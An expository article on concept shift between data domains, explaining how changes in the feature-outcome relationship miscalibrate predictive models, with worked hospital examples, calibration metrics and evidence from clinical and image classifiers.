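# Concept Shift Between Domains: Finding the Features Behind It and Why It Miscalibrates Models

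## Background: domains, kinds of shift and calibration

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a predictive model's input features and the outcome it predicts, between the setting that supplied its training data and a new one. It is one form of dataset shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. Under concept shift, a model's predicted probabilities can be wrong even though they still separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones, which makes the failure easy to miss.

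*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model with this problem. It estimates the chance of a long hospital stay after endovascular aortic repair, an operation in which surgeons line a weakened aorta from the inside. At its home hospital, predicted chances matched observed rates almost exactly. At a second hospital, the model still separated long-stay from short-stay patients very well, but its estimates of the chance of a long stay were far too low. Patients there were slightly younger and stayed longer on average, which, according to the paper, likely reflects differences in care pathways, discharge policies or referral patterns. Referral patterns affect which patients arrive, whereas a discharge policy affects how long a given patient stays. Comparing predicted with observed rates does not show which of these is responsible, which would be useful to know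 when repairing the model.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The source domain is the setting whose data trained the model, here the first hospital. The target domain is the new setting. Write X for the features (age, laboratory values, scan measurements) and Y for the label, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if not. Each domain has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which factors in two ways:

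P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, a patient's features come first, and the probability of the outcome depends on them. In the second, the outcome comes first and the features follow from it, as symptoms follow from a disease. Both products hold for any data. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Speech recognition is a familiar example. In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2023) cites recognisers with a word error rate of 4% on American-accented English and 11% to 55% on Indian-accented English, and attributes the gap to training data skewed towards certain accents. This is covariate shift only if a given sound stands for the same word in both accents; otherwise, P(Y|X) changes too.

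Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Sebastian Raschka's textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on half spam and half ordinary mail, then used on an inbox where only 10% of messages are spam but the spam looks the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same features go with a different probability of the label. Widmer and Kubat give an example in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996): "Mild weather means something else in Siberia and in Central Africa". A thermometer reading that counts as mild in one place does not in the other, even though the thermometer works equally well in both.

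Hospitals differ in all of these ways at once. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, lists coding practices, measurement frequency, treatment protocols and case mix among the things a model may learn from the database it was trained on. A difference in case mix changes P(X). A better treatment protocol changes P(Y|X) because it lowers the chance of death for patients with the same admission values. A coding habit that gives the same recorded value a different meaning often changes P(Y|X) too. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, transferred intensive-care models between a Dresden university hospital and the MIMIC-IV database. Some clinical features had a consistent physiological relationship with the outcome and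 transferred well, while others reflected how one hospital collects its data and could make the models transfer poorly.

Label shift has a complication that the tidy definitions hide, which is that it generally changes P(Y|X) too. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, derive the new conditional from Bayes' rule: multiply the source probability of each label by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For a yes/no label the result is simplest in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]:

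target log-odds at x = source log-odds at x + log[P_T(Y=1)/P_T(Y=0)] − log[P_S(Y=1)/P_S(Y=0)]

Here S and T mark the source and the target. The added term does not depend on x. For the spam filter it is log(1/9), about −2.2, so a message with a 90% chance of being spam in the training mixture has a 50% chance in the real inbox. P(Y|X) stays the same only where the features completely determine the label. Label shift is therefore a special kind of change in P(Y|X) that moves the log-odds of every case by the same amount.

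Real changes usually mix the types. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) instead judged cases where both factors change to be rarer than the pure types, and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". They gave no count of datasets to support the claim of rarity, and Piratla expects any combination in practice. The hospital evidence also favours mixture. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) compared the ten US hospitals with the most stays in a large intensive-care database and found that the data differed significantly between every pair. Demographic variables, vital signs and laboratory values all differed in distribution, and a causal-graph analysis suggested that the relationship between clinical variables and death also varied by hospital.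 How a shift is classified also depends on what the hospital records, since a change in an unrecorded variable can look like concept shift in the recorded ones.

### Rival names

The vocabulary is a mess, and anyone who searches the literature has to translate.

| Name | What its users mean |
|---|---|
| Prior shift, prior probability shift | Label shift |
| Domain shift | Often covariate shift; sometimes any difference between domains |
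| Virtual drift, sampling shift | A change in the features' distribution alone |
| Real drift, Y given X shift, conditional outcome shift | Concept shift |
| Concept drift | Concept shift over time; loosely, any change over time |
| Conditional shift | For some writers a change in the features given the label, for others a change in the label given the features |
| Population drift | Covariate shift for some writers; for others a change in label frequencies or in the label given the features |

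"Concept drift" is the oldest of the main terms. It appears in the title of Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing: Tracking Concept Drift* (1986), which concerns a program that learns from a stream of examples and has to distinguish noise from signs that the concept has started to change. Widmer and Kubat took up the term ten years later and attributed drift to a "hidden context". In one of their examples, a program balances the load on a computer cluster. It has data on the lengths of the processor and disk queues but not on the kind of work in them, so the same queue length means an overloaded machine at one time and a healthy one at another.

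The term "covariate shift" came from statistics, where Shimodaira (2000) introduced it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. By 2012 it was being used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues quoted a definition from a paper one of them had co-written, under which P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. "Population drift" was also used inconsistently. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* uses it for changes in the label frequencies or in P(Y|X), whereas Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as a synonym for covariate shift.

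In their own taxonomy, covariate shift can occur only where the features cause the label, and label shift only where the label causes the features. They also define concept shift narrowly. Where the features cause the label, P(Y|X) must change while P(X) stays fixed; where the label causes the features, P(X|Y) must change while P(Y) stays fixed. Lemberger and Panico drop the causal condition but keep P(X) fixed, as does Piratla. The narrow definition makes for clean examples, in which only the relationship between the inputs and the label changes, but it fits deployed models badly. None of the hospital pairs that Singh and colleagues compared would qualify, because the patients differ in every pair. Below, concept shift has the broader meaning of any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

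### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated on a distribution if, for every probability q it predicts, a fraction q of the cases given that prediction are positive. In symbols, P(Y=1 | f(X) = q) = q, where f(X) is the model's prediction. Calibration depends on the distribution, so the same model can be calibrated at one hospital and miscalibrated at another.

A reliability diagram shows this by grouping cases by predicted probability and plotting the observed frequency in each group against the mean prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence* reports these values for a model that predicts liver-cancer recurrence within 24 months of surgery, applied to 62 patients outside its development data. From the lowest-risk group to the highest, mean predictions were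 22%, 37.5%, 75% and 94.5%, and observed recurrence rates were 0%, 13%, 80% and 100%.

Calibration error summarizes the diagram as one number, the average absolute gap between prediction and observed frequency, weighted by group size. It is about 0.14 for these patients. Some of that is noise, because each group had only 15 or 16 patients. By the binomial formula, a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions would show an error of about 0.08 on average. Estimates of calibration error from small target samples therefore tend to be too high, and a comparison between domains needs samples of similar size.

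Two further numbers describe the direction of the error. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own log-odds:

log-odds of Y=1 = a + b × (model's log-odds)

The calibration slope is b, and a calibrated model has b = 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* reports a slope of 0.464 in its external patients, on the analogous scale for survival models. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* reports a slope of 2.196. The calibration intercept is a. Many analysts estimate it with b fixed at 1 and then call it calibration-in-the-large. A positive intercept means that the predicted risks are too low overall, and a negative one means that they are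 too high.

The aortic model had an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007 at the first hospital. At the second, the intercept was 1.633 and the slope was 0.859, with a confidence interval for the slope that includes 1. If the slope is taken as 1, that intercept multiplies every patient's odds of a long stay by about five, so a patient with a predicted chance of 10% has an actual chance of about 36% (confidence interval roughly 22% to 54%). Label shift would produce this pattern, but so would a discharge policy that raises every patient's odds by the same factor, and the intercept can't be used to distinguish the two.

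A calibration slope below 1 also does not prove that anything has shifted, because models that overfit a small sample give extreme predictions even for new patients at the hospital where they were trained. When Singh and colleagues moved logistic regressions for in-hospital death among ten hospitals, the median slope at the receiving hospital was 0.853. But each model was trained on fewer than 1,500 stays, and the median drop in slope compared with held-out patients from the original hospital was only 0.074. Pooling the hospitals into four regions, with 5,000 stays for each, raised the median slope to 0.968. Pooling both enlarges the sample and averages out the peculiarities of individual hospitals, so this result cannot show how much of the shortfall came from small samples and how much from those peculiarities.

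Ranking quality is separate from calibration. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every probability predicted by a calibrated model leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it underestimate risk by half. A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. The liver-cancer model had an AUROC of 0.978 on the same patients for whom its calibration error was 0.14.

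The Brier score and log loss reward both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y the outcome. Log loss is the mean of −log p for positive cases and −log(1 − p) for negative ones, and it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Predicting the true probability minimises the expected value of either score. Both scores also depend on how common the outcome is, which makes them hard to compare between domains. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy on a new cohort of 100 patients, a quarter of whom developed it. The model substantially overestimated the risk, with a calibration-in-the-large of −1.043, even though AUROC went from 0.708 to 0.718 and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.215 to 0.207. Those two scores alone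 would have suggested that the model had transferred well. A forecast of 25% for every patient would have had a Brier score of 0.1875, better than the model's.

### Importance weighting and recalibration

Importance weighting is the classical correction for covariate shift. It gives each source case the weight P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio of how common its features are in the target to how common they are in the source, and refits the model on the weighted cases. If patients over eighty make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, each of them gets a weight of three. Shimodaira showed that in large samples this ratio is the best choice of weight when the model's form cannot express the true relationship. When the form is correct, unweighted fitting converges on the right answer. The method needs unlabelled target cases to estimate the ratio, and it needs overlap, since weighting cannot make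 up for kinds of patients missing from the source. The weighted data still contain source outcomes, so weighting does not correct concept shift.

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and fits a map from its old score to a new probability, usually on a modest set of labelled target cases. Platt scaling passes the score through a logistic curve with a fitted slope and intercept. When the score is the log-odds, this is the same regression that defines the calibration slope and intercept. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number, T, and a T above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%. This can correct overconfidence, but with a yes/no label it cannot move a prediction of exactly 50%, so it could do little for the aortic model, whose error lay mainly in the intercept. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing step function, so it can follow a bend that the logistic curve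 would miss, but it overfits when there are few labelled cases.

All of these maps take only the old score as input, so two patients with the same score get the same recalibrated probability, even if the move to the new hospital has raised one patient's risk and lowered the other's.

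## Theory: why a change in the feature-label relationship miscalibrates a good model

A score of 30% is calibrated if the patients who receive it have an average risk of 30%, even if their individual risks differ widely. To work out how a new domain affects calibration, we therefore have to consider the average risk across all the cases that share a score.

### The calibration identity

Let μ_S(x) be the expected label given features x in the source domain, and μ_T(x) the expected label given the same features in the target domain. For a yes/no label, these are the probabilities of a positive outcome. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) use this notation in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, where they remark that concept shift can miscalibrate even a well-tuned model.

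Take any fixed model f and consider the target cases with score q. The frequency of positive outcomes among them is

E_T[Y | f(X) = q] = E_T[μ_T(X) | f(X) = q]

This holds because the features determine the score. Given X, the score carries no further information about Y, so one can average the label at each x first and then average over all the x that share the score. The average of f(X) over the same cases is simply q. Subtract q from both sides, then subtract and add μ_S(X) on the right:

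E_T[Y | f = q] − q = E_T[μ_T(X) − μ_S(X) | f = q] + E_T[μ_S(X) − f(X) | f = q]

The left side is the height of the target's reliability diagram above the diagonal at q. Its absolute value, averaged over the target's scores, is the calibration error. The first term on the right is the average change in risk among target cases with score q, which is the contribution of concept shift. The second is the model's error about the source relationship, averaged over target cases instead of source cases.

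If f equals μ_S, the second term is zero at every score, so any miscalibration in the target comes from concept shift. Better training on source data cannot help, because the model has already learned everything those data contain about P(Y|X).

The identity is exact, but it requires μ_S to be defined at the target's feature values. Where the source has no comparable cases, only the sum of the two terms is defined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the same point about measures of concept shift in general, whose usual definition fails when the two domains cover different feature values. This limitation matters for the photographs and sketches discussed below.

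### A worked example

Suppose two hospitals record two yes/no features, R for a patient referred from elsewhere and C for a chronic illness. The label Y is a long stay. R and C are independent, and each is present in half the patients at both hospitals. At the first hospital, the source, the log-odds of a long stay are −2 + 2R + C. The second hospital's are −2 + 0.5R + C, perhaps because it has a better discharge arrangement for referred patients. The model's score is the true probability of a long stay at the first hospital, given R and C.

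| R | C | Model's score (true source probability) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.378 |

Each of the four scores belongs to one kind of patient, so the first term of the identity is the difference between the last two columns. It is zero for patients who were not referred and about −0.32 and −0.35 for the two kinds who were. Each row holds a quarter of the patients, so the calibration error is about 0.168, compared with zero at the first hospital.

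The distribution of patient features, P(X), is the same at both hospitals, so every importance weight is 1 and a weighted refit would return the same model.

### When the model is calibrated only on average

Few real models equal μ_S. A model can be calibrated in the source domain merely because its errors cancel out among patients with the same score. In a new mix of patients, those errors may no longer cancel out, even if the relationship between features and outcome stays the same.

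Suppose the first hospital's relationship holds at both hospitals and the model takes only C as input. Among source patients without a chronic illness, half have a risk of 0.119 and half a risk of 0.500, so the model predicts their average, 0.310. For patients with a chronic illness it predicts 0.500. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated at the first hospital. If the second hospital receives 90% of its patients by referral, long stays occur there in 0.1 × 0.119 + 0.9 × 0.500 = 0.462 of the patients without a chronic illness and in 0.685 of those with one. The first term of the identity is zero because μ_T equals μ_S, and the second is 0.152 at the score 0.310 and 0.185 at the score 0.500.

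Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) give the exact condition for avoiding this in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. Under covariate shift there is a single μ for both domains, and the frequency of positives at score q is the same in both if and only if

E_S[μ(X) | f = q] = E_T[μ(X) | f = q]

The proof applies the averaging step used above once in each domain. The condition is much weaker than requiring the same distribution of features, because it constrains only one average per score. In their example, x follows a normal distribution centred on −0.5 in the source and on 0.5 in the target. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The inputs −1 and 1 then share a score of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5, so it doesn't matter that inputs near 1 are more common in the target and inputs near −1 less common. At that score, the model is wrong by 0.25 in both domains. The condition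 preserves the reliability curve whether or not the model was well calibrated in the source.

A model whose score always rises with a single feature x satisfies the condition, because each score corresponds to one value of x. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example with a true probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and an overconfident model that predicts 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). Shifting the inputs leaves the calibration curve unchanged, but the calibration error still depends on where the inputs lie. At x = 0 both probabilities are 0.5, but at x = 0.5 the true probability is 0.62 and the model predicts 0.92. Covariate shift can therefore raise the calibration error either by changing the curve or by moving more cases to scores where the curve was already off the diagonal.

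Pampari and Ermon (2020) deliberately produced the bent curve in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. They drew source and target inputs from two normal distributions with different covariances, kept P(Y|X) fixed, trained a small neural network that did not match the true relationship, and recalibrated it on source data with isotonic regression. Among cases with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive in the source, as calibration requires, but nearly 100% were positive in the target. Recalibration could even make the network's calibration in the target worse. They noted that a network able to learn the true relationship, the case f = μ_S, would have been calibrated in both domains.

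They remedied this by fitting the recalibration map with importance weights. With the true weights, the result came close to a map fitted on target labels. In the hospital example, the weights are 1.8 for referred patients and 0.2 for the rest, and the weighted source frequencies are exactly 0.462 and 0.685. This works only if the hospitals record who was referred.

### A shift in an unrecorded feature

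Suppose that neither hospital records R, so X consists of C alone. The patients, their outcomes and the model's predictions are the same as before, and so are the gaps of 0.152 and 0.185. The model predicts the source frequency at each value of C, so it equals μ_S and the second term is zero. The first term now accounts for both gaps in full, which means that omitting R from the data has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift.

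The general reason is again an average:

P(Y=1 | C) = Σ_r P(Y=1 | R=r, C) P(R=r | C)

P(Y=1 | C) can change because P(Y=1 | C, R) changes, which is concept shift in the full set of features, or because P(R | C) changes, which is a change in who the patients are. Someone who sees only C and Y cannot tell which changed. A change in the distribution of R leaves P(Y=1 | C) the same only if R makes no difference to the outcome once C is known, if the distribution of R given C stays the same, or if two changes offset each other. Widmer and Kubat's older term for this mechanism is "hidden context."

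C is also distributed identically at the two hospitals, so this case meets even the narrow definition of concept shift, which requires P(X) to stay fixed. All the importance weights are 1, so importance weighting, which worked earlier, has no effect here. The calibration error is 0.169, almost the same as in the first version of the example, but the cause is different and the predictions are now too low instead of too high.

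This limits what any search for shifted features can establish. The hidden influx of referred patients raises risk on the log-odds scale by 0.65 for patients without a chronic illness and by 0.78 for those with one. An analyst would correctly see a nearly uniform rise, slightly larger in the chronically ill, but could not tell from it that referral was the cause. Whether P(Y|X) changed depends on which features X includes, and a change does not by itself mean that the underlying biology or the hospital's treatment is different.

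### Errors that cancel

The identity averages over everyone with the same score, so opposite changes can offset each other. For example, two equal-sized groups might both have a score of 0.5 and a true rate of 0.5 in the source. In the target, one group's rate rises to 0.7 and the other's falls to 0.3. The first term of the identity is (0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0. Half of the combined group still has the outcome, so the model remains perfectly calibrated even though every prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

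Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this kind of error in *Beyond calibration* under the name of grouping loss: the loss that arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. The expected Brier score splits into three parts. Writing η(q) for the frequency of positives at score q and μ(X) for the true probability,

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − η(f))²] + E[(η(f) − μ(X))²] + E[μ(X)(1 − μ(X))]

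The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the noise that no model can remove. For the two groups after the shift, that sum is 0 + 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Before the shift, the Brier score was also 0.25, all of it noise. The shift therefore changed neither the calibration error nor the Brier score, even though a model that could tell the groups apart would now score 0.21. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift.

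Separate reliability diagrams for each group can reveal this, but a single diagram for the whole target population cannot, so we need to know which groups to check. The usual definition of calibration groups cases by their predictions, which *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) describes as one of many ways to decide which cases to treat as alike. A small calibration error in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

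### What ranking and averages reveal

Two short results help in reading the statistics that people usually report after a domain change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove both in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers.

Applying a strictly increasing map g to a model's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged in every domain. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the scores of a random positive and a random negative case. AUROC is the probability that S⁺ > S⁻ plus half the probability that S⁺ = S⁻. Because g is strictly increasing, g(S⁺) > g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ > S⁻, and g(S⁺) = g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ = S⁻, so both probabilities stay the same. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both such maps.

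A model that becomes less calibrated in a new domain may or may not also become worse at ranking patients by risk. At the second hospital, the perfect source model's AUROC drops from 0.768 to 0.619, because referred patients without a chronic illness now have a lower risk than unreferred patients with one, and the model still ranks them the other way round. If every patient's log-odds had instead been 1 lower at the second hospital than at the first, the calibration error would have been practically the same, at 0.171, but the AUROC would have been 0.763. Subtracting 1 from the model's log-odds would have corrected the model completely.

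No increasing map can repair the change in R. The best Platt map, fitted with unlimited target labels, has a slope of about 0.39 and an intercept of about −1.02, and it lowers the calibration error from 0.168 to 0.052. It still gives 0.264 to the patients whose risk is 0.182 and 0.195 to those whose risk is 0.269. Isotonic regression does better on calibration and brings the error to zero, but only by giving both kinds of patient the same prediction of 0.226. The miscalibration has become grouping loss. (The new tie also nudges AUROC up to 0.634; isotonic regression is non-decreasing rather than strictly increasing, so the proof does not cover it.)

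The second result is a lower bound on calibration error. With Q = f(X) and η as above, averaging over all scores gives

E[η(Q) − Q] = E[Y] − E[Q]

The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so

|E[Y] − E[Q]| ≤ E|η(Q) − Q| = calibration error

The calibration error is at least the gap between the mean label and the mean prediction. The two are equal when all the errors have the same sign, as in the R and C example, where the mean prediction is 0.405 and the long-stay rate at the second hospital is 0.237, a gap of 0.168. The bound is useful because means can be estimated from few labels. With 100 labelled target patients, the standard error of the long-stay rate is about 0.04, so the gap would be easy to detect, while each point in a reliability diagram would be based on only about 25 patients.

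Miscalibration depends on the gap between label and prediction rather than on the change in the label's frequency. If the target differs only in having healthier patients, the outcome becomes rarer and a good model's predictions fall too. For a model whose mean prediction is right in the source, Afrin and Shihab show that the target calibration error is at least the absolute change in the mean label minus the absolute change in the mean prediction. In the R and C example, the mean prediction does not change, so this lower bound equals the whole fall in the long-stay rate.

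A model can be miscalibrated even when the gap between its mean prediction and the mean label is zero. Afrin and Shihab give an example of a model that is calibrated in the source and scores half the cases 1/4 and half 3/4. In one target, nothing changes. In the other, the cases scored 1/4 are positive three-quarters of the time, and the cases scored 3/4 are positive a quarter of the time. The mean label and the mean prediction are 1/2 in every domain, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target and 1/2 in the second. The Platt map above is a milder case, since it matches the mean exactly and still leaves an error of 0.052. Telling such targets apart requires target labels, and without labels or some restriction on the shift, no procedure can guarantee a repair.

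### Image classifiers under shifts treated as covariate shift

Much of the evidence on how far covariate shift can damage calibration comes from image classifiers. Studies of these classifiers usually assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed because, for example, blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label. When there are many classes, they mostly compare a network's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice is correct. The identity also applies to this comparison if Y stands for "the chosen class is correct".

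In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two labelled photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They fitted temperature scaling on undistorted images. They also corrupted the test data of Criteo, a tabular dataset about online advertisements. The table gives the median and upper quartile of calibration error over all the corrupted versions.

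| Dataset | Median, no scaling | Median, temperature scaling | Upper quartile, no scaling | Upper quartile, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

Calibration error on the images rose with the strength of the distortion. Temperature scaling reduced it, but left it far too high under strong distortion, and slightly increased the error on Criteo. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks kept calibration error lower on images, with upper quartiles of 0.110 and 0.053. The Criteo result may reflect a change in P(Y|X) rather than covariate shift. If corruption replaces recorded values with wrong ones, the same recorded value goes with a different click rate afterwards.

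Dong and colleagues (2026) studied larger changes by training networks on one kind of image and testing them on another. For example, handwritten digits were paired with photographed house numbers (SVHN), and ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects. Without calibration, the error in the target domain ranged from about 9% to 81%, depending on the network and the pair of domains. The table gives four cases, in percent.

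| Target domain | Network | No calibration | Temperature scaling on source | Expectation consistency loss | Calibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 8.12 | 1.54 |
| SVHN house numbers | LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.03 |
| PACS photographs | ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 6.87 | 3.84 |
| ImageNet sketches | ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 1.47 |

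Temperature scaling on source data barely reduced the calibration errors. Expectation consistency loss, the paper's own method, trains the network to meet the theorem's condition that the average estimated probability at each score is the same in both domains. It uses unlabelled target images and cut the errors by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters in these cases. However, the estimates of P(Y|X) come from an extra output layer trained on source labels, so they are extrapolations on sketches. In most cases, the remaining errors are still several times larger than those of calibration with target labels.

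Dong and colleagues also directly compare the errors of three networks in the two domains. From source to target, the error rises from 1.54% to 16.2% for digits, from 3.84% to 22.3% for PACS photographs, and from 1.47% to 55.8% for sketches. The three source figures, including their standard deviations, are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the same networks calibrated with target labels. One set may be a copying error, so the size of the increase is less certain than the target errors.

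How much of this counts as covariate shift is debatable. No sketch matches a photograph pixel for pixel, so the two domains do not overlap, and source data cannot determine μ_S for a sketch. The assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains is reasonable for everyday objects, but it cannot be checked from the data. The largest calibration errors also arise partly because the network fails to recognise the images. The worst calibration error for house numbers was 81%. If all of that error is overconfidence, the network was right less than a fifth of the time on a task with ten classes.

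*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that, even for current models, recalibrating on source data improves calibration on clean or mildly corrupted images but can leave it worse than without recalibration when the shift is severe. This can happen, for instance, when a network is underconfident on source images but overconfident on target images. Temperature scaling fitted to the source images raises the network's confidence, which makes its overconfidence on the target images worse.

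In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, including new scanners, hospitals and regions, instead of artificial distortions. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated in the target domain than networks trained from scratch. Half of the tasks also changed the class frequencies, which generally changes P(Y|X), so the results cannot isolate the effect of covariate shift.

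For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration images, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved calibration in the target most reliably. The textures presumably lower the network's confidence on all images. But calibration in the source often got worse as calibration in the target improved. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for maps that take only the score once the reliability curve has moved. Suppose the frequency of positives at score q is η_S in the source and η_T in the target. If a map sends q, and no other score, to a new value, its errors at that value in the two domains add up to at least |η_S − η_T|. At the two hospitals, 50% and 18% of patients with a score of 0.5 have long stays, so the two errors add up to at least 32 percentage points whatever single number replaces 0.5.

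## Theory: what it means for a feature to carry the shift, and why labels are needed

In the two-hospital example, a correction that uses only the model's score cannot fix the predictions, but one that also uses referral can. It subtracts 1.5 from the predicted log-odds of every referred patient and leaves the other patients' predictions unchanged. Finding that correction requires knowing which features the change in risk depends on.

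### The conditional contrast

Lyu and colleagues measure the change in risk on a chosen scale. Let g be a strictly increasing function, such as the log-odds, or the identity function for plain probabilities. The conditional contrast at feature values x is

Δ_g(x) = g(μ_T(x)) − g(μ_S(x))

They look for a small set of features, A, such that some function of those features alone comes close to Δ_g(x). The shifted features are the members of the smallest such set. For the two hospitals, with R for referral and C for chronic illness, the contrast takes these values:

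| R | C | Contrast in log-odds | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.318 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.354 |

In log-odds the contrast is −1.5R, so A contains only R. In probability the contrast also depends on C, because a fall of 1.5 in log-odds lowers different starting probabilities by different amounts, so strictly A contains both features. But a function of R alone that gives −0.336 to every referred patient is off by only 0.018. An analyst who counts an error of up to two percentage points as "close" would therefore still name just R.

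The scales can disagree by much more. Suppose the log-odds fall by 1 for every patient, as they could under label shift. The contrast in log-odds is then constant and A is empty, so this is a concept shift with no shifted features. In probability, the fall ranges from 0.07 for the patients at lowest risk to 0.23 for those at highest risk, so an analyst working on that scale would name features that merely predict the outcome. Conversely, a change that adds five percentage points to everyone's risk leaves A empty in probability but not in log-odds.

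The better scale depends on the purpose. The calibration identity is in probabilities, so the probability contrast determines the calibration error. Log-odds give a shorter list of shifted features when only the label frequencies have changed. The contrast is zero in the same places on both scales because g is strictly increasing. The statement "nothing has changed for patients who were not referred" is therefore true on either scale, and it is safer than "referral is the only shifted feature".

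### Correlated, combined and missing features

Even on a fixed scale, there may be more than one smallest set of features. If both hospitals record body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a contrast that is a function of one column is also a function of the other. This exact ambiguity disappears if every combination of feature values occurs, because a contrast that is a function of each of two feature sets must then be a function of the features they share.

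The problem persists in practice when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Suppose the hospitals also record whether each patient arrived by ambulance transfer. Half of all patients did, and this feature agrees with R for 95% of all patients. The contrast is still −1.5R, but a function of ambulance transfer alone accounts for 81% of its variance. Only patients for whom the two features differ provide evidence that referral is the better choice, and a target sample of 100 contains about five of them. Lyu and colleagues accordingly prove that their estimate of the contrast approaches the true one as the sample grows, but they do not claim that their basic method recovers A exactly, which would require stronger assumptions, including that every shifted feature has a large enough effect to detect.

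The answer also depends on how the hospitals define their columns. If the change in risk depends on pulse pressure, which is systolic minus diastolic blood pressure, A has one member when the hospitals record pulse pressure and two when they record only the separate readings. Leaving out a variable can create a contrast in the remaining features where there was none, as happened with the unrecorded referrals. The list of shifted features therefore describes how risk changed across the recorded columns, and a feature on it need not have caused anything.

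Without overlap between the domains, there is no contrast to describe. Afrin and Shihab encountered this problem with language models that grade answers to eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summarization. They trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their wording, and its median AUROC was 1.0. By this measure, the two sets of questions had almost no overlap, too little to estimate a contrast in terms of wording. The models' scores all lie between 0 and 1, and a contrast in P(Y|score) does exist wherever both domains have the same scores. But the score is its only feature, so it cannot show which kinds of question have become harder to grade.

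### Why testing one feature at a time misleads

Comparing P(Y|X_j) between the domains separately for each feature X_j is a common shortcut, but Lyu and colleagues warn that it flags spurious shifts when predictors are correlated. As with the unrecorded referrals, P(Y|X_j) averages over the features it leaves out, so it can change when their distribution does. It can also change because the relationship between risk and another feature has changed, even if the features are uncorrelated.

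Imagine a clerk at each hospital tosses a coin for every patient and records the result. Among patients with heads, 40.5% have a long stay at the first hospital and 23.7% at the second. Given enough patients, a test of P(Y|coin) would flag the coin. The same kind of test would also flag chronic illness, since the long-stay rate falls from 31.0% to 15.1% among patients without one and from 50.0% to 32.3% among patients with one. Both changes come entirely from referred patients.

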